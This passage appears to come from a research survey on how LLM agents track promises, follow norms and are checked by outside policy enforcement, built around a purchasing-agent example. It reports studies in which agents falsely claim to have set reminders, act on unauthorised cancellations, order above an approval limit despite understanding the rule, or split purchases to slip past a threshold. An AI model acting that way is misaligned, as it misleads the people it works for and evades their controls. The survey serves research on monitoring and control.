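| Model | Nothing added | Rule | Creditor's name | Creditor's name and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 72% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 46% | 74% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 31% | 47% | 58% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 33% | 37% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Only the status line substantially reduced override, and it did so in every model that had a serious problem except Llama. For unauthorized release, the rule and the creditor's name mattered more. The rule cut the rate from 64% to 37% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% in gpt-6.1-sol, and adding the creditor's name lowered those rates to 10% and zero. In gpt-6-luna, the rule barely helped (58% to 55%), but the creditor's name lowered the rate to 19%. Adding the status line made little further difference to unauthorized release.

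The researchers conclude that information about ownership alone can make override worse, but their prompt suggests a narrower explanation. The record naming the creditor still began with the words "Open commitment" even after the creditor had cancelled. The models therefore saw a false status along with the correct name, and the false status may have made override worse. Either way, a builder shouldn't show an agent a list of promises that nobody updates.

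They also argue that larger models are better at tracking what has happened but no better at knowing who may cancel. The comparison within one family supports this only weakly, because Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B differ in release and numerical precision as well as size. Switching on extended reasoning in the small models was a better test. Override fell from 67% to 33% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% in Gemma. But a model that remembers cancellations better will also remember the invalid ones, and without the policy, unauthorized release net of forgetting rose from 9% to 23% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 11% to 46% in Gemma.

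### A ledger that the agent keeps itself

A deployed agent would have to keep its own record of its promises, so the researchers gave five of the models a commitment ledger with two tools, one for adding a promise and one for changing its status to open, released, done or on hold. The software displayed the ledger after every new message. The researchers instructed the models to record each promise and each change, but didn't specify who could release a promise. They left out gpt-6.1-sol because it had no override to correct.

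| Model | Override, no ledger | Override, ledger | Correct, neither | Correct, policy | Correct, ledger | Correct, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 0% | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |

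The override columns are from runs without the policy. For a run to count as "correct", the agent also had to inform the creditor when it acted on a delegate's cancellation or on a true report that the task was impossible.

The ledger nearly eliminated override in four of the five models, but by itself it hardly improved the share of correct runs except in gpt-6-luna. When an invalid cancellation arrived, the models recorded it in the ledger as a release in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on the entry. Gemma's rate of unauthorized release, net of forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%. The policy corrected this in the models that could apply it. False entries fell to zero in gpt-6-luna and 1% in Qwen3.8-27B, but only to 68% in Llama.

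Every model did best with the ledger and the policy together, but with this many episodes, only gpt-6-luna's gain over the policy alone is clearly larger than chance. The researchers report that the combination matched or beat the best of the perfect records. That comparison favors the ledger, because the runs with perfect records didn't include the policy. Combining the policy with a perfect record would show how many of the remaining errors come from bad bookkeeping.

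Separate evidence supports using ledgers to remember what to do later. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models on a simulated week of errands, some of which changed or were cancelled. The best of eight set-ups reached an F1 of 65.1%. Agents that kept a running to-do list came second with 62.8%, and acted at the wrong moment less often than agents in the other competitive set-ups.

The chat workplace was much simpler than a real one. Every message was scripted and in English. The creditor mentioned the task again only if the assistant asked, and nobody else answered questions. When gpt-6.1-sol found that a colleague's claim was false, it often asked that colleague about it, got no reply and held off, which counted as dropping the promise. The researchers also wrote the assistant's promise and entered it in the ledger, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model notices that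 it has promised something. That could easily be the harder part when a promise is as casual as "sure, I'll look into it".

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Some promises fail before anyone can cancel them. The buyer may promise to answer the supplier on Friday, but if its software runs only when a message arrives and nobody writes to it that day, it can't answer, even if it remembers the promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from largely the same team, defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the agent is set up, so software can detect this from a single reply.

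They distinguish three types of failure:

- **capability:** the agent has no means of doing the thing, as when it promises an email without an email tool;
- **temporal:** the agent won't be running at the promised time and can't schedule anything;
- **agentive:** somebody else would have to act and the agent has no way to ask them, as in "a colleague will call you back".

An agent can fail in two related ways even when it has the right tool. It may promise a reminder and never call the reminder tool, which Tang and colleagues call an unanchored promise, or it may report "reminder set" when it has set nothing.

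The benchmark has 293 requests that invite such promises, like "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". The agents answered them in five set-ups: no tools, basic tools such as a calculator, and basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system for reaching human staff. One model, given no information about the set-up, picked out the promises in each reply, and fixed rules then determined whether the agent could keep them.

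Without tools or a description of their runtime, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made empty commitments in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have completed actions in another 8.7%, a total failure rate of 45.9%. With a scheduler, the total fell to 14.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools. Its rate was low mostly because it explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own.

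The 45.9% failure rate on such requests is probably an overestimate. Human annotators agreed with only 69% of the failures that the checker flagged in a sample. Tang and colleagues calculate that the rate is at least 31.5% if every such disagreement was a false alarm. Over half the requests came from templates, and the models failed on these more often than on requests from real collections. Few conversations contain such requests. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, and most of these were false alarms.

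Changing the persona changed the kind of promise the models made. As a generic assistant without tools, they promised action by a third party in 1.3% of their commitments. As a customer support agent for a power company, they did so in 27.3%, although they failed less often overall (30.6% of replies). The support persona seems to have led the models to speak for an organisation, even though they had no colleagues to carry out what they promised.

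Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. They added plain facts about the runtime to the prompt, or a "capability card" with instructions such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third remedy ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
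|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting replies looks best, but the checker that triggered the rewrites also scored the results, so the gain may be partly circular. Rewriting also made the replies more honest but left the tool calls unchanged, so a user who could have had a reminder still didn't get one. For a buyer that has to answer by Friday, a more useful safeguard would hold back the message to the supplier until the scheduler had confirmed the task.

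### Commitments that software checks before and after action

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built such checks around pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. Each agent has information that the other lacks. In one task, an agent can see an order for a crafting table, while its partner can see which of them has to make it. Depending on who makes it, one agent must hand over either wooden planks or the finished table.

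Instead of discussing the job, an agent sends a proposal with its own steps and the steps it wants its partner to take. In simplified form:

```
SELF  obtain 8 oak planks > deliver 8 oak planks to partner
REQ   partner: craft 1 crafting table
```

If the partner's plan is compatible, software turns the proposal into two commitments, in the four-place form introduced earlier:

$$C(\text{sender},\ \text{partner},\ \top,\ H) \qquad C(\text{partner},\ \text{sender},\ H,\ T)$$

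The symbol $\top$ means the sender's commitment is unconditional. $H$ is the verified handover of the planks and $T$ is the finished job, so the partner owes nothing until it has the planks.

Before the agents act, the software checks that the named agents and skills exist, that both plans give the same item and quantity for the handover, and that no step depends on its own completion. Afterwards, it checks the agents' inventories and the game world to confirm the handover and the result. It records the handover as an event, so the sender still gets credit even after its partner has used up the planks.

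Zhu and colleagues tested the checks by introducing deliberate faults, with 256 trials of each. The software rejected every malformed or mismatched proposal before the agents acted on it, and caught every delivery of the wrong item or too few items at the handover. In another condition, the agents agreed on the wrong job. They passed every commitment check but failed the task in all 256 trials, because the checks only compare what agents did with what they agreed to do. The same problem arose without deliberate faults when models had to choose the job from a written description. In 2,181 of the 2,198 task failures that occurred after agents had made a commitment, they had done the wrong job as agreed.

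The compact proposals were more efficient than dialogue, with almost no difference in success. With the same DeepSeek model in both conditions, pairs completed all 768 tasks using the compact proposals and 766 through dialogue. Dialogue took 2.8 times as many output tokens (the units of text that a model generates), and the mean time to reach a commitment was 6.2 seconds rather than 4.3. But the dialogue agents also had to submit a structured proposal and a formal acceptance, which the software checked in the same way. The experiment therefore compares two ways of reaching a checked commitment, and doesn't show how the agents would have done without one.

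A further test with a small local model suggests that most of the saving came from brevity. The model took a median of 2.27 seconds to reach a commitment in the compact notation, 7.07 seconds when it wrote the same fields in JSON, a common but wordier data format, and 7.13 seconds in free conversation.

Longer commitments also helped on types of task that the small model hadn't seen in training. Agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded in 98.1% of these trials, compared with 91.3% for agents that decided again after each stage. That advantage might shrink in a changing environment. In these trials, the Minecraft worlds didn't change, messages always arrived, and no agent released or cancelled a commitment halfway through.

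### Memory, rules and state

Remembering the text better wouldn't have prevented most of these failures. The small models that booked an unwanted room still had the cancellation, and their own acknowledgment of it, in the conversation. They needed the current state of the promise in a form they would use when they acted. The agents that promised reminders they could not send lacked an accurate account of what their own software could do.

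Marking a record as revoked isn't enough, because something has to enforce the revocation. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* that none of five agent memory systems enforced revocations by default, so agents acted on revoked facts.

Rules and state also can't replace each other. A ledger without a release rule preserved the wrong cancellations, and the small models still carried out promises that no longer stood when they had a release rule but no ledger. Similarly, in the scheduler results, giving models facts about the runtime didn't make them call the tool they had. In Minecraft, agents could still commit to the wrong job even though both the rules and the records worked.

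For the buyer's promise to the supplier, a sound record would need the creditor's identity, the current status, and who last changed it and with what standing. It would also need a link to the scheduled task that will send the answer and, afterwards, evidence that the answer was sent. Each study tested only part of this, and none tested a conflict of interest in which an agent that kept its own ledger stood to gain from marking a debt as released. The buyer would face that conflict if a cheaper offer arrived on Thursday, which is a reason to have the supplier, or software that neither agent controls, confirm any release before the ledger changes.

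## How an agent uses these structures when it decides

Even an accurate record of a promise has no effect unless the agent uses it when choosing an action. When the supplier's offer arrives, the buyer has a norm about approval, a role record that names the approver, an estimate of how badly the factory needs the sensors, and an open promise to answer by Friday. These can favour different actions. Researchers who built agents from logical rules specified exactly how to settle such conflicts, while most builders of LLM agents leave this to the model.

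### Four components and a priority order

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) divides an agent's reasoning into beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, whose initials give the design its name. Beliefs describe how the agent expects the world to be. Obligations are external motives, and desires are internal ones. Intentions result from the agent's earlier decisions.

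Each component contains rules of the form "if $a$, then $w$". The agent starts from what it has observed and builds up a set of conclusions, $E$, called an extension. A rule can add its conclusion when

$$a \in E \quad \text{and} \quad \neg w \notin E$$

A rule qualifies only if its condition is already in the set and its conclusion doesn't contradict anything there. If several rules qualify, the agent uses one from the component with the highest priority. It then goes back to its beliefs to work out what follows, and repeats the process until no rule adds anything.

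Suppose the supplier offers delivery tomorrow if the buyer orders today, but finance takes a day to answer requests. The buyer's rules might be:

```
Intention    always                        =>  buy the sensors
Obligation   buying, price above €5,000    =>  get approval first
Obligation   not getting approval first    =>  report to finance
Desire       buying                        =>  order today
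Belief       getting approval first        =>  not ordering today
Belief       ordering today                =>  not getting approval first
```

The outcome depends on whether obligations or desires have priority. The letters in each agent's name give its order:

| Stage | BIOD agent | BIDO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The price is €6,000 | The price is €6,000 |
| Intention | Buy the sensors | Buy the sensors |
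| Next component | Obligation: get approval first | Desire: order today |
| Back to beliefs | It can't order today | It can't get approval first |
| Last component | The desire to order today contradicts this, so it adds nothing | The approval duty adds nothing, but the reporting duty now applies |
| Decision | Wait for finance | Order today and report the breach |

Broersen and colleagues call the BIOD agent "social" and the BIDO agent "selfish". They consider only six of the 24 possible orders of the four components, those that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs is engaging in wishful thinking.

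The selfish buyer considers its duty to report only after it has decided to order, although having to report might have changed that decision. Broersen and colleagues discuss a similar case from earlier work. Al can't do a job for both Bob and Chris, and he must tell Bob if he is going to let him down. The job may be trivial, but Al could become known as unreliable if he drops it without telling Bob, so he should consider the duty to tell Bob before he chooses. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete extensions and passes them to a separate component, which picks one. The buyer could then compare "wait a day" with "order today and report". Broersen and colleagues list several ways to pick, including at random, but find drawbacks in all of them and leave the question open.

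Even a social agent can break a rule because of an earlier decision. Suppose that on Monday the buyer expects a price of €4,800 and intends to order as soon as the offer comes. On Tuesday the offer comes, but the price is €6,000. A BIOD agent puts its intentions before its obligations, so the buyer orders without the required approval. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) calls agents "stable" when their intentions override their desires and obligations. A stable agent doesn't have to reconsider every plan, but a buyer with a spending limit needs to check its obligations again whenever the price changes.

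A single ranking of whole components is also crude. The manufacturer wants the approval rule to outrank speed, but it wouldn't want a rule about the format of order numbers to stop the factory. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) suggests splitting the components so that some obligations rank above some desires and others below. The designer then has to rank many more pieces and foresee which will conflict.

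### What enters the prompt

A language model works from its prompt, with no separate component for obligations and no fixed order for processing them. The builder's main decision is therefore what to put in the prompt at each step.

Gürcan and Challenger divide the persona record into two parts. The Persona Core contains what should stay the same across situations, such as the role, lasting traits, values, boundaries and responsibilities. The Persona State contains what changes, such as the agent's reading of the current situation, its immediate priorities and the state of its relationships. Norms, relationship models, commitments and memories are stored outside the model. At each step, the agent selects the relevant entries and puts them into the Persona State. For the sensor purchase, the result might be:

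```
PERSONA CORE
  purchasing agent for a maker of ventilation systems;
  courteous, careful with money, stays within its authority

PERSONA STATE, Tuesday 10:15
  situation:     supplier offers 40 sensors for €6,000,
                 delivery tomorrow if ordered today
  norm:          purchases above €5,000 need approval before ordering
  role:          the finance agent approves, through the approvals channel
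  relationship:  factory has sensors for nine days; another seller asks €6,900
  commitment:    answer the supplier by Friday (open)
```

This design doesn't require the model to remember anything between steps. Gürcan and Challenger describe long-term consistency as a property of the whole architecture rather than of the model. They would also let other methods, such as a planner or a rule engine, share the work, with a coordinating layer choosing which to use. They don't specify how the agent should select entries, although a norm the agent doesn't select would have no effect on that decision.

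They also place "longer-lived commitments" in the Core but propose an outside store for commitments, so the two copies can differ. If the supplier releases the buyer from a year-long purchase agreement and only the store changes, the prompt will still describe the agreement as part of the buyer's identity. In the chat experiments on promises, a record that still listed a cancelled promise as "open" may have led models to carry it out. It would be safer to keep every commitment in the store and limit the Core to dispositions such as reliability.

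### One decision from start to finish

The following table traces the buyer's response to Tuesday's offer:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the event | Software matches the message to the supplier's account and records an offer of €6,000 | The sender is an impostor |
| 2. Retrieve | Software looks up the relevant norms, roles, relationships and commitments | **Retrieval:** the search misses the approval rule or returns last year's threshold |
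| 3. Assemble the prompt | Software adds these entries to the Persona State | An entry loses its exception or its date when the software shortens it |
| 4. Interpret | The model works out that the rule covers this purchase and that approval must come before the order | **Interpretation:** the supplier suggests two invoices of €3,000, and the model treats them as two small purchases |
| 5. Settle the conflict | The model or a rule engine puts approval ahead of delivery tomorrow | **Conflict handling:** the model understands the rule but orders anyway because the factory needs sensors |
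| 6. Act | The buyer asks finance for approval and tells the supplier that it will answer by Friday | The buyer writes that it has asked finance but never calls the tool |
| 7. Update | Software records the pending request | The buyer asks finance again an hour later |

Three failures in this table can produce the same unapproved order, and they need different repairs. A builder can check the saved prompt first. If the approval rule isn't in it, retrieval failed, and rewriting the persona won't help. If the rule is there, the builder can ask the model whether the rule covers the purchase, without giving it the ordering tool. A wrong answer suggests that interpretation failed. If the model answers correctly but still orders when it has the tool, the conflict is the likely cause. This test is more reliable than the model's explanation of its choice, which may not match how it made the choice.

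Retrieval is the easiest of the three to fix. Many memory systems look for entries whose wording resembles the current message, so they may miss a rule about "expenditure" when the message is an offer of sensors. The software could instead load every purchasing norm whenever an offer arrives.

A builder can bring back a fixed order in ordinary code to resolve conflicts between norms. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running LLM agents over long periods, ranks norms on 14 levels, with ethical norms at the top, legal norms next, and professional and aesthetic norms further down. In its example, a user asks the agent to send a client an unreviewed report without going through the operator, the party that runs the agent. The system treats the request as a professional requirement and the operator's authority over reports as a legal one. The agent refuses because the legal level is higher.

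The operator writes the agent's own norms in a file that doesn't change while the agent runs, so nobody can talk the agent into a new ranking. A ranking settles conflicts consistently, but it depends on interpreting the conflict correctly, and most of the judgement is in assigning the levels. If the file listed the operator's authority as merely professional, that authority would rank equally with the user's main demand. A supplier that described late delivery as a danger to factory workers might get its request treated as an ethical matter.

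### How well models interpret norms

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, from March 2026, tested how models interpret norms, using stories about five of them: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being on time, and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six versions. In two, somebody follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, somebody breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. The sixth involves a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when others break norms. In it, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who let the offence pass.

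Each of the 30 stories appeared both as text of about 100 words and as a four-panel comic strip. Five models answered eight questions about each, such as what the norm was, whom it applied to, and whether anyone had broken it. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers. Two outside evaluators each checked the stories about one norm and gave almost identical answers.

| Model | Text | Images |
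|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3. Metanorms were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75% across text and images, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations. The models had particular trouble recognising that someone was punishing the bystanders. The manufacturer would need a model to understand this kind of rule if, for example, finance faced a penalty for not reporting a buyer that ordered without approval.

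These scores are slightly inflated, because the answer to three of the eight questions is "no" in five of the six versions. The questions also concern what other people did, and they use norms that appear many times in any model's training data. A buyer has to apply an unfamiliar company rule to its own next action, often when it has a reason to find an exception.

Models did much worse on complicated written rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require a model to apply real rules, including ones on immigration and housing, to the facts of a case. On the hardest questions, the best scores were 44.4% in a set with numerical answers and 46.6 out of 100 in the housing set, measured by F1 averaged over the possible answers. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, so that a program draws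 the conclusion. Translating them lets people inspect the reasoning, but the program still gives the wrong answer if the translation loses a condition. These results were published in April 2026, and the newest models would probably do better.

Models make some errors even with one-line rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wason selection task, a psychology puzzle about which cards a person must turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. One rule is that if it is sunny, the guard must unlock the door. The cards read "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving". The right choices are "sunny" and "guard leaving", since only these could reveal that the guard didn't unlock the door on a sunny day. Three of nine models got this right. Three others chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", the two cards that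 repeat the words of the rule.

The paper presents this item as an example of an error, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. In a purchasing department, the same mistake would lead an auditing agent to check whether approved orders were expensive, when it should check whether any unapproved orders were expensive.

### Adding a norm module

One response to these weaknesses is to give the agent a separate part for handling norms. Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, built an early version of this for a newcomer that has to find out whose rules a group follows. Their agents live in an invented farming community and choose which of several fruits to harvest. One or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The other villagers follow fixed programs and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The newcomer, which runs on GPT-4, is told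 only that it should be a good citizen.

Before acting, the newcomer's module predicts whether the villagers would criticise a possible action and whether each chieftain would. It then compares these predictions with what happens, using the Weighted Majority Algorithm. Every source starts with equal weight, and each wrong prediction multiplies the source's weight by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is one half, a chieftain whose announcements have failed to predict criticism three times keeps an eighth of its original weight.

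In one experiment, the only chieftain had no authority, and the villagers criticised anyone who obeyed. With five villagers, the newcomer with the module stopped obeying almost completely, while a newcomer without it often kept obeying. But with only one villager, the module failed to correct the mistake of obeying. In another experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains, and the newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every condition. Sarkar and colleagues ran each condition only three times, with villagers who never disagreed among themselves.

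This method learns whom others obey, which may differ from who holds an institutional power. If most of the manufacturer's buyers ignored finance, a newcomer with this module would conclude that finance had no authority. A company with a role record should have its agents look up the approver there. The module is more useful in a group without written rules.

Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, use written norms instead. Their proposed agents write and test software alongside people. Like BOID agents, they have beliefs, desires and intentions, but they also have a memory and can ask a language model whether, for example, a task is feasible. A "normative reasoner" checks for violations at three points:

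- **Goals:** the agent rejects or revises a goal that would require storing users' data against a privacy rule.
- **Plans:** among several ways to build a login system, it discards one that puts secret access keys in the code.
- **Actions:** if a faulty logging tool records users' internet addresses, it notices and removes them.

In BOID, a desire can override an obligation. Here the norms remove options before the agent chooses, so the buyer would never have an unapproved order among its candidate plans. This is safer when the rules are complete, but when every plan breaks a rule, the agent has no way to choose the least serious violation.

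The agents also turn ordinary language into commitments. When a human team leader says "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours" (a pull request is a proposed code change), the system creates a commitment from the leader to the coding agent. It can then generate follow-up messages and, if the leader misses the deadline, a new commitment, such as passing the review to someone else.

Dam and colleagues' norms have a subject, an object, an antecedent and a consequent, much like Singh's. But in one of their examples, the subject is the coding agent, which expects the object, the testing agent, to run a privacy test. In Singh's form, the subject of such a norm is the party that has to act. If two companies exchanged norms without agreeing on which party is the subject, each duty could be assigned to the wrong agent. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agents, but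 list the normative reasoning and its evaluation as future work.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) separates norms from goals more strictly. It argues that most current agents "flatten" both into a single process, so nobody can inspect or contest how the agent weighed them. In its design, a logic-based module determines which kinds of action are permissible, the language model looks for the most effective permissible action, and a guard checks the result. When the system gets a case wrong, a human adviser or committee tells it what it should have done and why, and the system adds this to its rules.

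The hard part is matching norms to tool calls. Norms concern kinds of action, such as "buying above €5,000 without approval", while the model produces particular calls. Some part of the system has to decide whether two €3,000 orders placed an hour apart count as the forbidden kind of action. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Separating norms from goals makes an error easier to find, but it doesn't remove the need for interpretation.

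### Written norms and learned norms

A company can write down its approval threshold, but much of what a good buyer does is custom, such as making as much small talk as a supplier expects. If agents could learn such norms by watching, nobody would have to list them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with norms that no model could know from training. A newcomer joined two other agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol or replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke it, the others answered only "No response." and withheld their reasoning.

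A newcomer that could see its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Adding a module that looked for the norm and edited the newcomer's answers helped considerably. The module also told the newcomer that the group had norms and that they mattered, and this hint may explain part of the improvement.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents habits unrelated to the rule, and newcomers copied these too. In one case, the norm was a single symbol, but the module's written summary listed it with another symbol and two odd words, as if all four were required. The whole group followed the norm, while the habits belonged to individual agents, so comparing the agents should have largely distinguished the two. Modules that took into account when the group refused to answer copied fewer habits, but still copied many.

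Children also imitate pointless actions, but they do so less when imitation has a downside. To test whether models would too, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits that used up words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Gemma 4 31B was the strongest model in the earlier tests, but its accuracy and its compliance with the norm both fell by more than half. The word limit itself may have caused some of this loss by leaving less room for reasoning. Still, these newcomers often confused what is usual with what is required, as described earlier.

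Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let the group make its own norms. Their agents fish from a shared lake. If $R$ fish remain after a round's catch and the lake can hold $K$, the stock at the start of the next round is

$$R + rR\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right)$$

The fish grow at a rate $r$ of 0.2 in the harsh environment and 0.6 in the rich one. When a lake that can hold 100 fish has 50 left, 5 new fish appear in the harsh environment and 15 in the rich one. The agents don't know the growth formula. They see their own results and those of a few others, and can give up some of their own resources to punish another agent. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a one-sentence norm, the group votes, and all agents receive the winning text. Each agent begins with either an altruistic principle, such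 as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

In the harsh environment, groups of larger models lasted longer when they began as altruists, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting principle. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 lasted longer than any other model, often reaching the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic groups of smaller models failed because they took too little and an agent starved.

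To find out what kept groups going, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both, in runs with three of the models:

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about others' success | 17.6 |
| A voted norm | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure is inferred from the overall average of 21.0, assuming that this average covers all four versions equally, as the reported statistics suggest. Without a vote, seeing which agents did well made little difference, perhaps because the most successful agent in the short term is often the one that overfishes. Groups that started out selfish and had only the vote survived for 38.2 rounds on average, but GPT-4o lasted only 16.7 rounds with the vote alone, so the best arrangement may depend on the model.

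The voted norm was learned in the sense that no designer supplied it, but every agent received it as an explicit sentence. Together with Wynn and colleagues' results, this suggests a practical compromise. A buyer that notices an apparent custom could write it down as a proposal, ask someone at the company to confirm it, and treat it as a habit until then. Rules whose violation would do significant harm, such as the approval threshold, should be in writing from the start.

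### Do norms require a designed mind?

BOID's builders knew where their agent stored an obligation and when it would take effect, but nobody knows this about a language model. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) criticizes classic research on norms in multi-agent systems for assuming a mechanism that the experimenter designed. For instance, a model of how norms spread by punishment assumes that agents respond to punishment in a known way. Some definitions of norms also require human abilities, such as understanding what others believe, and could miss norms that language models maintain by different means.

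They propose to look only at behaviour, with three tests. Suppose buyers from many companies all begin to answer suppliers within an hour:

1. **Regularity:** have the buyers' response times become more alike?
2. **Social maintenance:** if suppliers can no longer reward fast buyers or penalise slow ones, does the pattern disappear?
3. **Several possible outcomes:** in similar markets, do buyers sometimes settle on a different response time?

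If the pattern survives without rewards or penalties and never depended on them, it may only reflect how the model was trained. If every market ends up at one hour, the situation determines the result, so the group hasn't settled on a norm. The third test can give different results for the same kind of agent, depending on the size of the group. In one study, pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word. Small populations agreed on different words in different runs, but populations above a certain size agreed on the same word every time. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

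Anagnou and Salge also point out that most experiments give the agents their motives, for example by telling them to maximise points. A real purchasing agent may be told to "get a good deal" while its training inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score, so nobody can use a payoff table to predict which customs many such agents would develop.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and argues that systems built on optimisation can't respond to norms at all. On this view, they are instruments rather than agents, and there is no category in between.

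Outside records are a good reply to part of this. Chopra and Singh's software uses messages and database entries to check whether the buyer has violated the €5,000 rule, which requires no assumption about what goes on in the model. A role record identifies the approver in the same way, and a ledger shows what the buyer owes even after the manufacturer replaces the model. People already hold companies to contracts without deciding whether a company has a mind. If the buyer really is only an instrument, the ledger can list the manufacturer as the debtor.

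But the reply doesn't cover rules that depend on what the buyer knew, such as one that treats a buyer deceived by a forged approval differently from one that knowingly ordered without approval. For a language model, the nearest available evidence of what it knew is whether the forged message was in its prompt. The manufacturer also can't predict from records whether the buyer will comply, or whether a penalty would change its later behaviour. Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may respond to criticism by apologising and promising to improve, then act exactly as before. Before relying on a penalty, the manufacturer would have to compare the buyer's orders before and after it.

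## Monitoring and sanctions outside the agent

The manufacturer can make unapproved orders impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or it can leave them possible and impose a consequence, called a sanction, when it detects one. Both methods operate outside the model, but they have different requirements.

### What blocking and penalising each require

To regiment the €5,000 rule, the manufacturer can have the ordering tool reject any larger order that has no recorded approval. But the tool blocks only the acts its designers listed. The buyer could still place two orders of €3,000, pay through a different tool, or email "we accept" to the supplier, which may create a contract without any order in the system. The manufacturer therefore has to identify every way to buy something and route each one through the check. It also has to write in every exception beforehand, or the tool will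 block an unapproved order even when a production line has stopped and finance is offline.

A sanction doesn't need a complete list. Someone who reviews the month's purchases can see that two orders placed an hour apart were really one. What a sanction needs is detection and a cost that matters to the agent. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a simple condition for deterrence:

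$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $\Delta\pi$ is what the agent gains from a violation, $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and $S$ is the expected cost of that penalty. Suppose the buyer has a savings target and can get a €200 early-order discount by skipping approval. If audits catch one unapproved order in five, the penalty must cost the buyer at least €1,000.

It isn't obvious what works as a penalty for a language model. A fine can deter the model only if it appears in the model's input and sets back a goal the model is pursuing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists other sanctions. A platform can lower an agent's reward or reputation score, take away a capability such as a tool, or restrict its participation, from limiting its trading partners to excluding it permanently. Losing a tool or a market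 limits the harm an agent can do even if the loss doesn't deter it. For example, lowering the buyer's spending limit after a breach protects the manufacturer by blocking later orders rather than by deterring the buyer.

### Checking actions against a formal policy

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a recent system for regimentation, called FORGE. It checks actions before they take effect, like the deontic runtime policies described earlier, but it also keeps a graph of the messages and tool results that may have influenced each action, so a rule can block an email that contains secrets if an untrusted document influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The approval rule might read:

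```
Deny(a) :- PlacesOrder(a), price(a) > 5000, not ApprovedByFinance(a).
```

This rule denies action *a* if it places an order priced above €5,000 that finance hasn't approved. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through the check and the facts the check relies on are accurate.

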